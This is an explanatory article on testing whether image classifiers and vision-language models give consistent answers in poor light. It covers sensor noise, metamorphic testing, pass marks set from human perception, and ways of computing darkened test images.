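# Testing whether vision models stay consistent in poor light

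## What poor light does to an image, and what a consistency test asks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks the name of what it shows from a fixed list. Driver-assistance systems use classifiers to recognise traffic signs, and some phone apps use them to tell people with low vision what is in front of the camera. A consistency test in poor light checks whether the classifier gives the same answer when the same scene is more dimly lit.

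A camera on a fixed post photographs a stop sign at noon and again at dusk. A classifier labels the noon picture "stop sign" and the dusk one "speed limit". At least one label must be wrong, and a tester can know that without having seen the sign. This example is invented, but *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a similar case in which a steering network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly turns left in a road scene, but turns right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy of the same picture.

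Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by weights that are set during training. The early layers respond to edges and colours, and the deeper ones to larger things such as wheels or faces. The last layer produces a score for every name on the list, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1. The name with the highest score is the label, and its score is the model's confidence. Suppose the noon picture gets 0.55 for "stop sign" and 0.40 for "speed limit". If dusk shifts 0.08 from the first to the second, the scores become 0.47 and 0.48 and the label changes, although little has changed inside the network. Confidence can also drop sharply, say from 0.95 to 0.60, while the label stays the same. A confidence of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 95 in 100 such answers are right. Testers have to measure separately how well confidence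 matches accuracy, which is called calibration.

### From photons to an 8-bit picture

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, roughly one per pixel, that turn photons into electric charge. Photons land at random. Two exposures of the same grey wall under the same lamp will therefore give a pixel two different counts, and if the average count is N, the spread around it is about √N. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) treats this spread, called shot noise, as a fundamental limit for ordinary light sources, one that better electronics cannot remove. The signal is N and the noise is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

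N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, which is a random error of 1 percent. A pixel that collects 100 photons has a ratio of 10, an error of 10 percent. The noise falls from 100 photons to 10, but it matters more because the signal falls faster. Photographers measure light in stops, each a halving or doubling. Losing two stops halves the ratio, and losing four leaves one sixteenth of the light and a quarter of the ratio. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) gives this ratio, the square root of the photon count, as the upper limit for an otherwise perfect camera.

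Real cameras stay below that ceiling, and further below it in the dark, because their electronics add noise. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) models this noise, which includes read noise from the circuit that reads out the charge, faint horizontal stripes, and rounding when a converter turns voltage into whole numbers. Read noise does not shrink as the scene gets darker. If it amounts to 5 electrons per pixel, the signal-to-noise ratio barely changes at 10,000 electrons, from 100 to 99.9, but at 10 electrons it falls from 3.2 to 1.7. Wei and colleagues estimate that a conventional sensor needs about 1,000 photons per pixel for a photograph, and associate moonlight with about 10 and starlight with about 1. They also found that in extreme low light a leftover offset differs between the colour channels, which tints the whole picture.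 The tint could matter as much as the grain for a classifier that relies on the red of a stop sign.

The camera next applies gain, which photographers know as the ISO setting. Gain makes a dim picture brighter, but it multiplies signal and noise together, so the ratio between them does not improve. Auto-exposure, the camera's own choice of shutter time, aperture and gain, can turn a nearly dark room into a picture of normal brightness with a lot of grain. The brightness of a picture is therefore a poor guide to the light in the scene. A light meter reading is not enough either. *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) points out that two sensors facing the same scene at the same lux (the unit of light falling on a surface) can collect different numbers of photons because their size and exposure time differ.

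The sensor's output is not yet a viewable picture. A chip called the image signal processor fills in missing colours, balances them, reduces noise and applies a tone curve, and the camera then usually compresses the result as a JPEG. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps for phones. Too little noise reduction leaves grain and too much smears fine detail, and the processor often adjusts the strength to the gain. At dusk it can therefore remove road texture that was clear at noon, without leaving any visible noise to explain the loss.

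The tone curve compresses the 10 to 14 bits of the raw reading into 8 to 10, and an 8-bit picture has 256 tones per colour. A dark scene has few tones even before this compression. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 tones, but each stop of underexposure halves the range the scene occupies, so a scene recorded four stops too dark uses only the lowest 64. Brightening the file afterwards spreads those 64 tones further apart but doesn't add new ones.

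*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes the stages of the image processor as designed to make images more pleasing to people, which is a different goal from keeping the information a classifier needs. Each manufacturer also keeps its settings private, and Delbracio and colleagues note that two manufacturers can buy the same processor and tune it to produce different pictures. Many phones also merge a burst of frames, which reduces noise when the scene is still but can leave ghost edges when something moves. The same classifier may therefore give consistent answers with one camera but not with another. Because a result in poor light depends on both the camera and the model, a test record that names only the model is incomplete.

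### Dim, dark, flat, blurred, dazzled

People use "poor light" for several faults that call for different test images. In a dim scene, little light falls on the surfaces. Underexposure means that the camera recorded too little light, which can happen even at noon if the shutter is too fast or another setting is wrong. A dim scene may still give a bright picture if the shutter stays open long enough.

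Low contrast is different again, a small difference in brightness between an object and its surroundings. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, produced it by pulling every pixel towards mid-grey. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and contrast c, the formula is

new value = c × old value + (1 − c) / 2

At 5 percent contrast, black becomes 0.475 and white 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image looks flat, as in fog, but not dark. ResNet50, a widely used classifier of the time, classified 74 percent of a standard set of photographs correctly at full contrast and 7 percent at 5 percent contrast. After brief further training on images of random contrast, it classified 71 percent correctly at 5 percent contrast. The networks are old, so these figures don't describe current models. They suggest that accuracy can fall steeply because the training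 images didn't include similar conditions, even when the image still contains enough information to classify it.

A longer shutter time increases motion blur. A car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 centimetres during an exposure of a thousandth of a second and about 46 centimetres during one of a thirtieth. A classifier that fails on the longer exposure may handle darkness well and be failing because of the blur, which a test on parked cars would not reveal.

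Poor light also includes glare, in which too much light reaches part of the sensor, saturates the pixels there and destroys the detail. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) lists among real accidents the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the camera failed to pick out a white truck against a bright sky. Testing on progressively darker images would not have exposed that weakness. Glare and darkness can also occur together at night, when headlights dazzle a camera that has increased its exposure for a dark road.

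Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) point out in *TestifAI* that a lane-detection model may handle fog and motion blur separately but fail when both are present. In their check, a model that gets 90 percent right under one change and 80 percent under another should get 72 percent right under both if the two act independently. If the measured figure is well away from 72, the changes interact and separate tests will be misleading.

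### Right, wrong and unstable

Accuracy is the share of images that get the correct label. Consistency means giving the same prediction for the same scene at different light levels, whether that prediction is right or wrong. Reliability is stricter than either because it requires the correct label at every light level where the system has to work. The table sorts the possible outcomes for one pair of pictures of a stop sign. A tester compares the darker picture with the one in good light, called the well-lit reference.

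| | Label on the well-lit reference is correct | Label on the well-lit reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Darker image gets the same label** | Consistently right: "stop sign", then "stop sign" | Consistently wrong: "speed limit", then "speed limit" |
| **Darker image gets a different label** | Unstable: "stop sign", then "speed limit" | Unstable: "speed limit", then "stop sign" or some third label |

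Only the top left cell is useful to a driver. The agreement rate is the share of darker images whose label matches that of their reference. It adds up the two cells in the top row, so it cannot distinguish between them. A program that labeled every picture "stop sign" would score 100 percent. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) studies this weakness in vision-language models (which take an image and a question and answer in text) reading figures. A model that repeats the same mistake under every harmless change passes the consistency check.

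Accuracy can also hide changes in a model's labels. Suppose a model sees the same 100 scenes at noon and at dusk, and labels 80 correctly each time. If it gets the same 20 wrong both times, its labels may have hardly changed. But if the 20 it gets wrong at dusk are different from the 20 at noon, its labels have changed on 40 scenes. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the labels scene by scene.

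Published work does not keep these terms distinct, so readers have to check what each study measured. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, call a classifier more consistent when its accuracy varies less across image conditions. By that measure, a model with 80% accuracy in both conditions is perfectly consistent, even if it gets different scenes wrong in each. Arif and colleagues write that a robust classifier should keep its predictions when the image changes, but their robustness score is accuracy on changed images. Both measures are reasonable, but neither can replace an agreement rate.

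### Testing without the right answer

A consistency test shows a model a scene in good light, shows it the same scene after the light has changed, and compares the two outputs. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers had long had to check programs without knowing the correct output. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking the relations between outputs from different runs instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, no one can easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the program returns 34 one way and 36 the other, it has a bug.

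*DeepRoad* (2018) writes the general rule as an equation. For a program p, a change f to the input and a matching change g to the output,

p(f(x)) = g(p(x))

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output must change when its input changes in a given way. For the sine function, changing the sign of the input must change the sign of the output. In a test of light, the tester darkens the picture, and the model must give it the same label as the original. The tester stores the prediction on the unaltered image and uses it as the reference for the altered ones, as *SETA* (2026) does for a driving system made of several models.

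Consistency tests are attractive because they need no labels, which are slow and expensive to make and for some settings hardly exist. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the method under water, and reports that a small number of image changes was enough to produce wrong predictions. Without labels, however, a tester can find the right row of the table above but not the right column, and so cannot tell a model that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong. Even a modest set of labelled scenes is enough to tell the two apart.

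Two tools from 2017 brought label-free checks of this kind to driving networks. In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues altered a picture until one of three networks disagreed with the other two, and they imitated lighting changes by adding or subtracting the same amount at every pixel. DeepTest compared a steering network with itself, because a car should steer much the same in any light. Since several steering angles can be safe, Tian and colleagues allowed a tolerance, but they measured it from the human driver's angle, so the check still relied on labels. At one setting they counted 330 violations from simple image changes across three networks, 144 of them from brightness changes. However, all the brightness changes they listed made the picture lighter, and neither tool reproduced the noise of a dark scene.

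A metamorphic relation that expects the same answer holds only while the right answer stays the same. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) notes that a violation may point to a fault in the program or to a case that the relation never covered. (Finding no violation does not prove the program free of faults either.) Some labels should change with the light, such as "daytime street" or the state of a lamp that comes on at dusk. *TigAug* (2025), on traffic-light detection, uses two relations for this reason: a change of weather or camera effect should leave the detector's output unchanged, while a change in the traffic light itself should change the output to match. An image can also be too dark to have a right answer. With one photon per pixel, an ordinary camera may record nothing that anyone could recognise as a stop sign, so a changed label at that light level is not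 evidence against the classifier.

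## Setting the range of light and the pass mark

An image can be too dark to have a right answer, so the tester has to choose the darkest level to include. The tester also has to choose a pass mark, the lowest result that counts as good enough. The tester should make both choices before running the model on any images, because someone who has seen the results can easily pick the pair that gives the verdict they want.

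Suppose a classifier has agreement rates of 99, 98, 97, 94, 80 and 55 percent at six progressively darker light levels, and the pass mark is an average of 90 percent. The classifier fails with an average of 87 percent, but passes with 94 percent if the tester leaves out the darkest level. A tester who has already seen the results can sincerely argue that this level was unrealistic. Adding easy levels also raises the average. If the pass mark is instead 90 percent at every level, the classifier passes down to the fourth level and fails at the fifth, regardless of which other levels are tested.

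### From the place of use to a list of light levels

The range of light in the test should come from the system's operating conditions, which are the stated range of light and other circumstances in which it may work. A car that drives at night needs a test in moonlight, but a robot that stays in a lit warehouse does not. The table gives round figures for the light in four places. Light levels in real places can differ from these figures several-fold, so a tester should measure the light on site with a meter. The last column converts each figure to stops below 10,000 lux, using log₂(10,000 / lux).

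| Place | Typical light in lux | Stops below 10,000 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, out of direct sun | 10,000 | 0 |
| Office | 500 | 4.3 |
| Lit street at night | 10 | 10 |
| Unlit road under a full moon | 0.2 | 15.6 |

Direct sun can reach 100,000 lux, and a moonless road can be a hundred times darker than a moonlit one. If the exposure is fixed, the picture darkens by as many stops as the scene does. Auto-exposure recovers some of the brightness but adds blur and grain. Ten stops separate daylight from a lit street, so steps of two stops give a well-lit reference, L0, and five darker levels, L1 to L5. The lux figure should be the light level at the object the model has to recognise. A street that averages 10 lux may have 1 lux between the lamps, and on an unlit road the light on a pedestrian depends mostly on how far away the headlights are.

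The test also needs to vary distance. A far object covers fewer pixels, which leaves fewer noisy readings to average, so darkness does more harm at long range. The right distances, like the light levels, depend on how the model will be used. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during a one-second reaction and needs about 14 more to stop under hard braking on a dry road, so its camera has to recognise a pedestrian from at least 28 metres away. Each combination of light level and distance needs its own result.

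Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, built a grid of this kind for vision-language models. They used the 3D program Blender to render one person in a desert, an open field or a ship wharf, as a common type of security camera would record the scene. For the distances they turned to a British and European standard for video surveillance, which sets out how many pixels per metre a human viewer needs in order to detect, observe, recognise or identify someone. They took the midpoints between neighbouring thresholds and converted them to metres with the geometry of a simple camera:

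distance = (pixel rows × focal length) / (pixels per metre × sensor height)

A camera with 1,080 rows of pixels, a 2.8 mm lens and a sensor about 3 mm high records 43.8 pixels per metre at a distance of 23 metres. The other two distances are 10.8 and 5.4 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall is about 320 pixels high at 5.4 metres and 74 at 23 metres. The farthest distance is still too short for the car above, but that is acceptable for a benchmark modelled on fixed cameras.

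The light settings are day (morning, noon and evening), night (midnight) and night-vision. For night-vision, software brightened the midnight pictures, removed noise and raised the contrast; no infrared lamp was used. Yee and colleagues asked each model whether a person was visible and had it answer 1 or 0. They tested 16 open vision-language models of at most 8 billion parameters, the commercial GPT-4o-mini of 2024 and the object detector YOLO11x, so the results do not describe the largest current models. They treated a model as unreliable in operation if its accuracy was below 80 percent.

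The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, in percent, at 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres, followed by how many of the 18 models reached 80 percent.

| | Day | Night | Night-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95.1 / 85.4 / 53.5 | 62.8 / 54.3 / 47.0 | 63.9 / 56.4 / 50.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 / 95.8 / 73.8 | 69.3 / 63.2 / 60.3 | 79.9 / 74.6 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9 / 99.6 / 93.8 | 81.2 / 79.2 / 75.7 | 77.2 / 75.5 / 71.3 |
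| gemma-3n-E2B | 100 / 99.7 / 98.8 | 75.1 / 76.4 / 79.5 | 86.2 / 82.7 / 88.4 |
| gemma-3-4b | 100 / 100 / 100 | 92.7 / 90.7 / 75.6 | 91.3 / 88.1 / 81.4 |
| Models at 80% or more | 16 / 15 / 6 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 4 |

GPT-4o-mini averages 89.5 percent by day, well above the pass mark, but fails at 23 metres. Night-vision processing helps most models but makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse, so testers cannot assume that brightening an image makes it easier for a model to interpret.

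At night, the right answer depends on whether people could make out the figure. Annotators judged 2,000 pictures, and a statistical model extended their judgements to the rest. In validation, it agreed with the annotators on about 90 percent of the pictures, so a difference of a few points between two models in the night columns may come from the labels. The labels probably also explain why gemma-3n-E2B appears to improve with distance in the dark, because more of the far figures count as invisible and "no" is the right answer more often.

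At night, gemma-3-4b averages 86 percent accuracy, which is above the 80 percent pass mark set by Yee and colleagues, although they conclude that every vision-language model becomes effectively non-operational at night. Its macro-F1 is only 52. Macro-F1 averages one score for "person" and another for "no person", so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. If 92 of 100 pictures contain a visible person, a program that always answers "yes" gets 92 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of 48. The high accuracy of gemma-3-4b may come largely from favouring the more common answer. Whether any model passes at night therefore depends on the measure, so a test plan has to specify the measure as well as the pass mark.

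The pass mark is based on what person detectors achieved in earlier studies, and a car that missed one pedestrian in five would meet it.

### A limit taken from human sight

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, based the pass mark on human decisions instead. If a change in the picture does not affect a person's decision, they argue, it should not affect the model's either. To test this, they had to measure how much a picture has changed for a human viewer, then find how much change people tolerate.

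The setting of a brightness slider is a poor measure of change, because the same setting hides the objects in a bright picture and reveals those in a dark one. Hu and colleagues built on visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the information a viewer could draw from the original picture survives in the altered one. A VIF of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a value above 1 means that the altered picture is clearer than the original. Their visual-change score is

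visual change = 0, if the change is invisible or VIF is above 1

visual change = 1 − VIF, otherwise

A second formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, returns infinity when a change is invisible. In one example, a brightness change scores 0.507 and a heavy defocus blur of the same photograph scores 0.985. VIF suits changes that weaken the signal locally or add noise to it, but not a shifted camera, so two photographs that do not line up would get a high score for a reason unrelated to the light.

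The researchers chose eight changes to test from a checklist of hazards in computer vision: brightness, contrast, defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. They recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture, which gave 40,000 answers on altered pictures and as many on originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The originals needed human answers too, because a person who sees a picture for a fifth of a second may miss a car that an unhurried annotator would find.

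Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to compare human accuracy in each interval with accuracy on the originals. They describe the upper limit of the human-tolerated range as the point where accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount, but their written procedure stops at the first interval where the probability of a drop reaches 5 percent, which would come earlier. The exact rule is therefore somewhat unclear, and anyone who repeats the method should choose one in advance. A second limit marks where people's answers stop agreeing with the answers on the original. For this limit, they used agreement on the 5 percent of pairs that had changed least as the baseline, because people do not always answer alike even on those pairs.

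The limits below are for the two changes closest to poor light, on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of very small, blurry-looking pictures.

| | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: agreement | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The running text of the same paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness on ImageNet, so a tester who adopts a limit should record which figure they used. The limits for agreement under a contrast change are 0.28 in one collection and 0.86 in the other, which is hard to reconcile with any general fact about human sight.

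### The two requirements and the 95 percent rule

Correctness preservation requires that the model's accuracy on altered pictures within the human-tolerated range be at least its accuracy on the originals. It needs labels. Prediction preservation requires that the model keep its label on altered pictures at least as often as it does on pictures that have hardly changed. It needs no labels, and the share of labels kept is an agreement rate. In both cases the shortfall is

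d = required value − obtained value

and a model with a d of zero or less meets the requirement. Because a tester only ever has a sample, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 pictures, computed the spread σ between batches, and passed a model only if

d + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0

The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided test at 95 percent confidence.

The classifier ResNet-50 needed an accuracy of 0.9956 under brightness changes but reached 0.9917. This shortfall of 0.0039 means 83 errors in 10,000 pictures instead of 44. The model never changed its label on barely changed pictures, so its required preservation was 1. It reached 0.9937, which means 63 changed labels in 10,000. Both shortfalls are above zero, so the model fails even before the spread is taken into account.

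None of the 13 models passed with 95 percent confidence, partly because of the rule itself. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the shortfall in accuracy was 0.0045 and the spread was 0.0061. The model failed because 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 is 0.0145, which is above the limit of zero. To pass with that spread, its accuracy on the noisy pictures would have had to exceed its accuracy on the originals by 0.010. That was impossible, because its accuracy on the originals was already 0.9953. A tester can keep the logic of the rule but replace the zero with a tolerated loss, written down beforehand. With a tolerated loss of 0.02, ResNet-50 would pass. The spread also depends on the size of the batches, so the plan has to fix that as well.

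Hu and colleagues also report that some models with high accuracy ranked low on prediction preservation. Under brightness changes, a model listed as "aug+deep" ranked first of six at keeping its accuracy and fifth at keeping its labels. Its shortfalls were 0.0012 and 0.0036, smaller than either spread in the noise example, so another draw of pictures might well reorder the six. The gap is wider for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, where a model called RLATAugMixNoJSD ranked second of seven on accuracy and last on preservation. But in the same list, a related model, RLAT, loses 4.8 points of accuracy while changing only 2.3 percent of its labels. A model's label changes whenever a correct answer becomes wrong, so those two figures cannot describe the same pictures. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of how often accuracy and consistency diverge in practice.

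### Where the human limit fits badly

People only had to say whether there was a car. Telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign takes finer detail, so people would presumably reach their limit at a smaller change. The limits also depend on the pictures. For brightness, the table shows that the limit for accuracy falls from 0.87 on ImageNet to 0.78 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues say that each combination of task, kind of picture and kind of change needs its own human data, but the data can be reused for pictures of the same kind. They refitted their curves on random subsets containing 60 percent of the pictures and found no significant difference, and they expect data on road scenes to hold for other scenes from the same area, taken with similar cameras. Collecting new data is also fairly quick. The 5,000 answers for one kind of change took 1,000 seconds of viewing time in all.

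A more serious objection for tests in poor light is that changing the brightness of a well-lit photograph in software adds none of the grain, colour tint or smeared texture that a camera produces in the dark. The participants were also looking at lit screens. A limit of 0.87 measures how far someone can alter a daylight picture before people stop seeing the car in it. To get a limit for dusk, the tester would have to show people pictures taken at dusk with the actual camera.

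Both requirements compare a model with itself, so a classifier that is right 60 percent of the time in good light satisfies correctness preservation if it is just as accurate in poor light. Similarly, prediction preservation sets a lower threshold for a model that already changes its label on barely altered pictures. Under brightness changes, the model ANT_SIN needed only 0.993 where ResNet-50 needed 1. A pass mark built on these requirements therefore needs a fixed minimum score as well. Each requirement also covers the whole tolerated range at once, so good results on many mild changes can hide a severe drop near the limit unless each light level has its own pass mark.

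Whether the human limit is too strict or too lax depends on the use. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard for a model to match, but they keep it to make the comparison fair. A slow indoor robot that can stop and take another picture may not need to match people at all. For a car the limit may be too lax, because people overlook pedestrians on dark roads, and a model required to work only within the range people tolerate may fail where they do. Two hundred milliseconds is also much less time than a driver usually gets, and some pictures suit a model better than a person. Human performance indicates what a model can reasonably be expected to see, but how much a failure matters has to come from an analysis of the whole system, and linking the two is still difficult. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti,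 Hawkins and Burton (2025) say that systematically specifying traceable safety requirements is one of the most significant challenges in assuring systems that use machine learning.

### From one limit to a whole curve

The same group later extended the method in *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) from classification to tasks such as object detection, where a model has to find an object as well as name it. They split the task into parts and set a human limit for each. *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to that work, sets the limit for the whole task at the lowest limit of any part. If people can still find a car at a visual change of 0.9 but can name it only up to 0.7, the limit for the whole task is 0.7. The supplement also proves that a model that meets the requirement for every part meets it for the whole task, provided that the overall score is the product of the part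 scores or rises with that product.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, answered the objection about cars. Their 7,718 participants chose among 16 categories, and there were 14 kinds of change. They also gave up the single limit. For people and for each model they drew a curve of accuracy, and another of consistency, against visual change from 0 to 1, and took the area under the curve as the result. The area is the average performance over the whole scale. One index then measures how close a model comes to people:

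index = 1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the model's) / (area under the human curve)

If the area under the human curve is 0.80 and people lead the model by an area of 0.20, the index is 0.75. Parts of the range where the model does better than people do not raise this index, and a second index records them.

No model matched human accuracy over the full range, and only the best matched human consistency. Under Gaussian noise, 3 of 21 models were at least as consistent as people throughout, and those three were also more accurate than people once the visual change passed 0.85. Human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then quickly. People reacted almost identically to four kinds of noise, while the models handled some better than others. Testers can therefore reuse human data from one of these kinds of noise for another, but they have to test the model on each.

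Shen and colleagues also checked how well existing test pictures cover the scale. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of ImageNet photographs altered at five fixed strengths, covers 59 percent of the scale for brightness, while their own 50,000 pictures, altered at random strengths, cover all of it. A series of light levels can have similar gaps, because two steps that are equal in stops may look very unequal to the eye. Computing the visual change at each level before the test shows where an extra level is needed. The public code for the 2022 check, on the page *Requirement checking method*, needs MATLAB to compute the image-quality scores. Shen and colleagues published their later version in Python.

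The curve still does not show how a model performs in the dark, because the brightness change in the 2024 work comes from ImageNet-C, where it makes pictures lighter. The area under a curve is also better for comparing models than for deciding whether one passes, because it gives every degree of change the same weight, including degrees the system will never encounter. Shen and colleagues allow other weights, and suggest giving heavy snow more weight for a system that works in the Arctic. For a car that drives at night, most of the weight would go to the darkest levels in its operating conditions.

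## Making dark test images by computation

A test needs a picture of each scene at each light level being tested, and the easiest way to get the darker ones is to compute them from a well-lit photograph. The computed pictures match the original pixel for pixel, and the original label still applies. Software can darken the pixel values in the finished file, values proportional to the light, or simulated raw sensor readings. Using values closer to the raw sensor readings makes the result more like a real dark photograph, but it requires more assumptions about the camera.

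### Changing the finished pixel values

The crudest methods add to, subtract from or multiply the pixel values in the finished image file. Subtracting 60 turns every value from 0 to 60 black but leaves the difference between pixels of 150 and 200 at 50. Dimmer light instead reduces all the sensor's readings in the same proportion.

ImageNet-C, the set of altered photographs mentioned earlier, has 15 kinds of change, and the one called "brightness" makes pictures lighter. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) say only that brightness varies with daylight, but the code shows that the change is towards lighter pictures. The software package YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the code and lists no changes to brightness. The code converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the three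 colour readings on a scale from 0 to 1. For pictures of ImageNet size, it adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value and caps the result at 1. At the strongest setting, black becomes mid-grey and mid-grey becomes white. No setting darkens the picture, so the ImageNet-C brightness score does not measure how well a classifier handles darkness.

The score is relative, which makes it easier to misread. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates at the five strengths and divide by the sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50 scores 57 for brightness, meaning 57 percent of AlexNet's errors, and this is its best result among the 15 kinds of change. Anyone who took that figure as a measure of performance in changing light would be relying on the network's most flattering number. (The same work introduced ImageNet-P, which uses sequences of slightly altered pictures to measure how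 often the label changes.)

The shot-noise change in ImageNet-C is more relevant to poor light. It treats a white pixel as if it had collected an average of 60 photons at the mildest strength and 3 at the strongest, so the signal-to-noise ratio of white falls from 7.7 to 1.7. The picture keeps its overall brightness, as it would in a camera that had raised its gain. But the code calculates photon counts from finished pixel values, so mid-grey gets half as many photons as white. A camera would have recorded about 22 percent as many as white, so the shadows in the test images have too little noise.

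In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied the values of 50,000 ImageNet pictures by 24 factors from 0.5 to 2.9, of which only five, from 0.5 to 0.9, darken the picture. At a factor of 0.5, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 85.8 to 80.0 percent and that of AlexNet from 71.6 to 58.3. At 2.9, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 53.9 percent, so the largest losses in the study come from lightening. The starting figures are also surprisingly high. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 56.5 percent for AlexNet on unaltered pictures, 15 points lower. One possible reason is that the networks had been trained on some of the 50,000 pictures, in which case the losses may be different on new pictures.

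### Darkening in linear light

Halving every value in a finished file looks like a loss of one stop, but it amounts to more than two. The tone curve has already lifted the dark tones, so the numbers in the file are not proportional to light. To darken a picture by a chosen number of stops (EV), the software has to undo the curve, reduce the light and apply the curve again:

linear value = (old pixel / 255)^2.2

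darkened value = linear value × 2^(−EV)

new pixel = 255 × (darkened value)^(1/2.2)

A mid-grey pixel of 128 has a linear value of 0.22. Reducing the light by two stops leaves a quarter of that, 0.055, which the curve converts back to a pixel value of 68. *DarkEQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses these formulas in a benchmark of questions about dark rooms for vision-language models. The table gives the values the formulas produce at the benchmark's five levels, rounded to whole numbers.

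| Level | Stops darker | Mid-grey (128) becomes | White (255) becomes | Different values left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | 128 | 255 | 256 |
| L1 | 2 | 68 | 136 | 137 |
| L2 | 4 | 36 | 72 | 73 |
| L3 | 6 | 19 | 39 | 40 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| L5 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

At L5 the exact result for mid-grey is 7.5, so software that drops the decimals instead of rounding gives 7.

The three formulas reduce to one:

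new pixel = old pixel × 2^(−EV / 2.2)

Darkening an image in linear light is therefore the same as multiplying its finished pixel values by the right factor. A factor of 0.73 darkens the image by one stop, and a factor of 0.5 darkens it by 2.2 stops. The darkest pictures in the 24-level set are thus only 2.2 stops below their originals, which is roughly the mildest level of DarkEQA.

The exponent of 2.2 is an approximation. Most picture files use a standard called sRGB, whose official curve becomes a straight line near black. At two stops the difference is small: mid-grey becomes 66 with the sRGB curve and 68 with the exponent. At nine stops, the sRGB curve turns mid-grey into 1 and white into 6, which leaves only seven values. Two testers can therefore both report a drop of nine stops and have very different pictures, so a test record needs to include the curve as well as the number of stops.

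Rounding to 8 bits also destroys detail. With sixteen values left, about 17 neighbouring tones merge into one, so a dark chair at 20 and the shadow behind it at 25 both become 1. A real camera may lose less, because it usually raises the gain before it reduces its finer raw reading to 8 bits. To find out how much of a model's failure comes from rounding, a tester can run the same dark pictures twice, once with the decimals kept up to the model's input and once rounded. If the camera in the finished system delivers 8-bit pictures, the test should include rounding at the same point in the processing chain as in the camera.

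Pictures made this way are dark but free of grain, however many stops the software removes.

### Imitating the raw sensor reading

Adding realistic noise requires working backwards from the finished picture to something like the sensor's output. Park and colleagues' software does this in five steps. It undoes the tone mapping, then the 2.2 curve, and converts the colours to those a camera sensor would record. It then reverses the white balance and brightness gains while preserving the highlights. Finally, it keeps only one colour reading at each point, because a typical sensor has a red, green or blue filter over each photodiode. The original camera's settings are unknown, so the software draws the colour conversion and the gains at random from plausible values.

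The noise follows the model by Wei and colleagues described earlier, and the software adds it in four parts:

- For shot noise, the software divides the signal by a factor between 100 and 300, draws a random photon count for each pixel, and multiplies the result back up.
- For read noise, it adds random errors that include occasional very large ones, plus the colour offset that tints dark pictures.
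- For row noise, the source of the faint stripes, it shifts all the pixels in a row by the same random amount.
- For quantization noise, it adds a rounding error of up to half a unit in either direction.

Read noise and row noise grow with a gain setting that the software also draws at random. The software then turns the raw reading back into a picture by balancing the colours, filling in missing colour values and converting the result for display. It darkens the picture only after these steps, by 2 to 9 stops depending on the chosen level, and then applies the 2.2 gamma curve and rounds to 8 bits.

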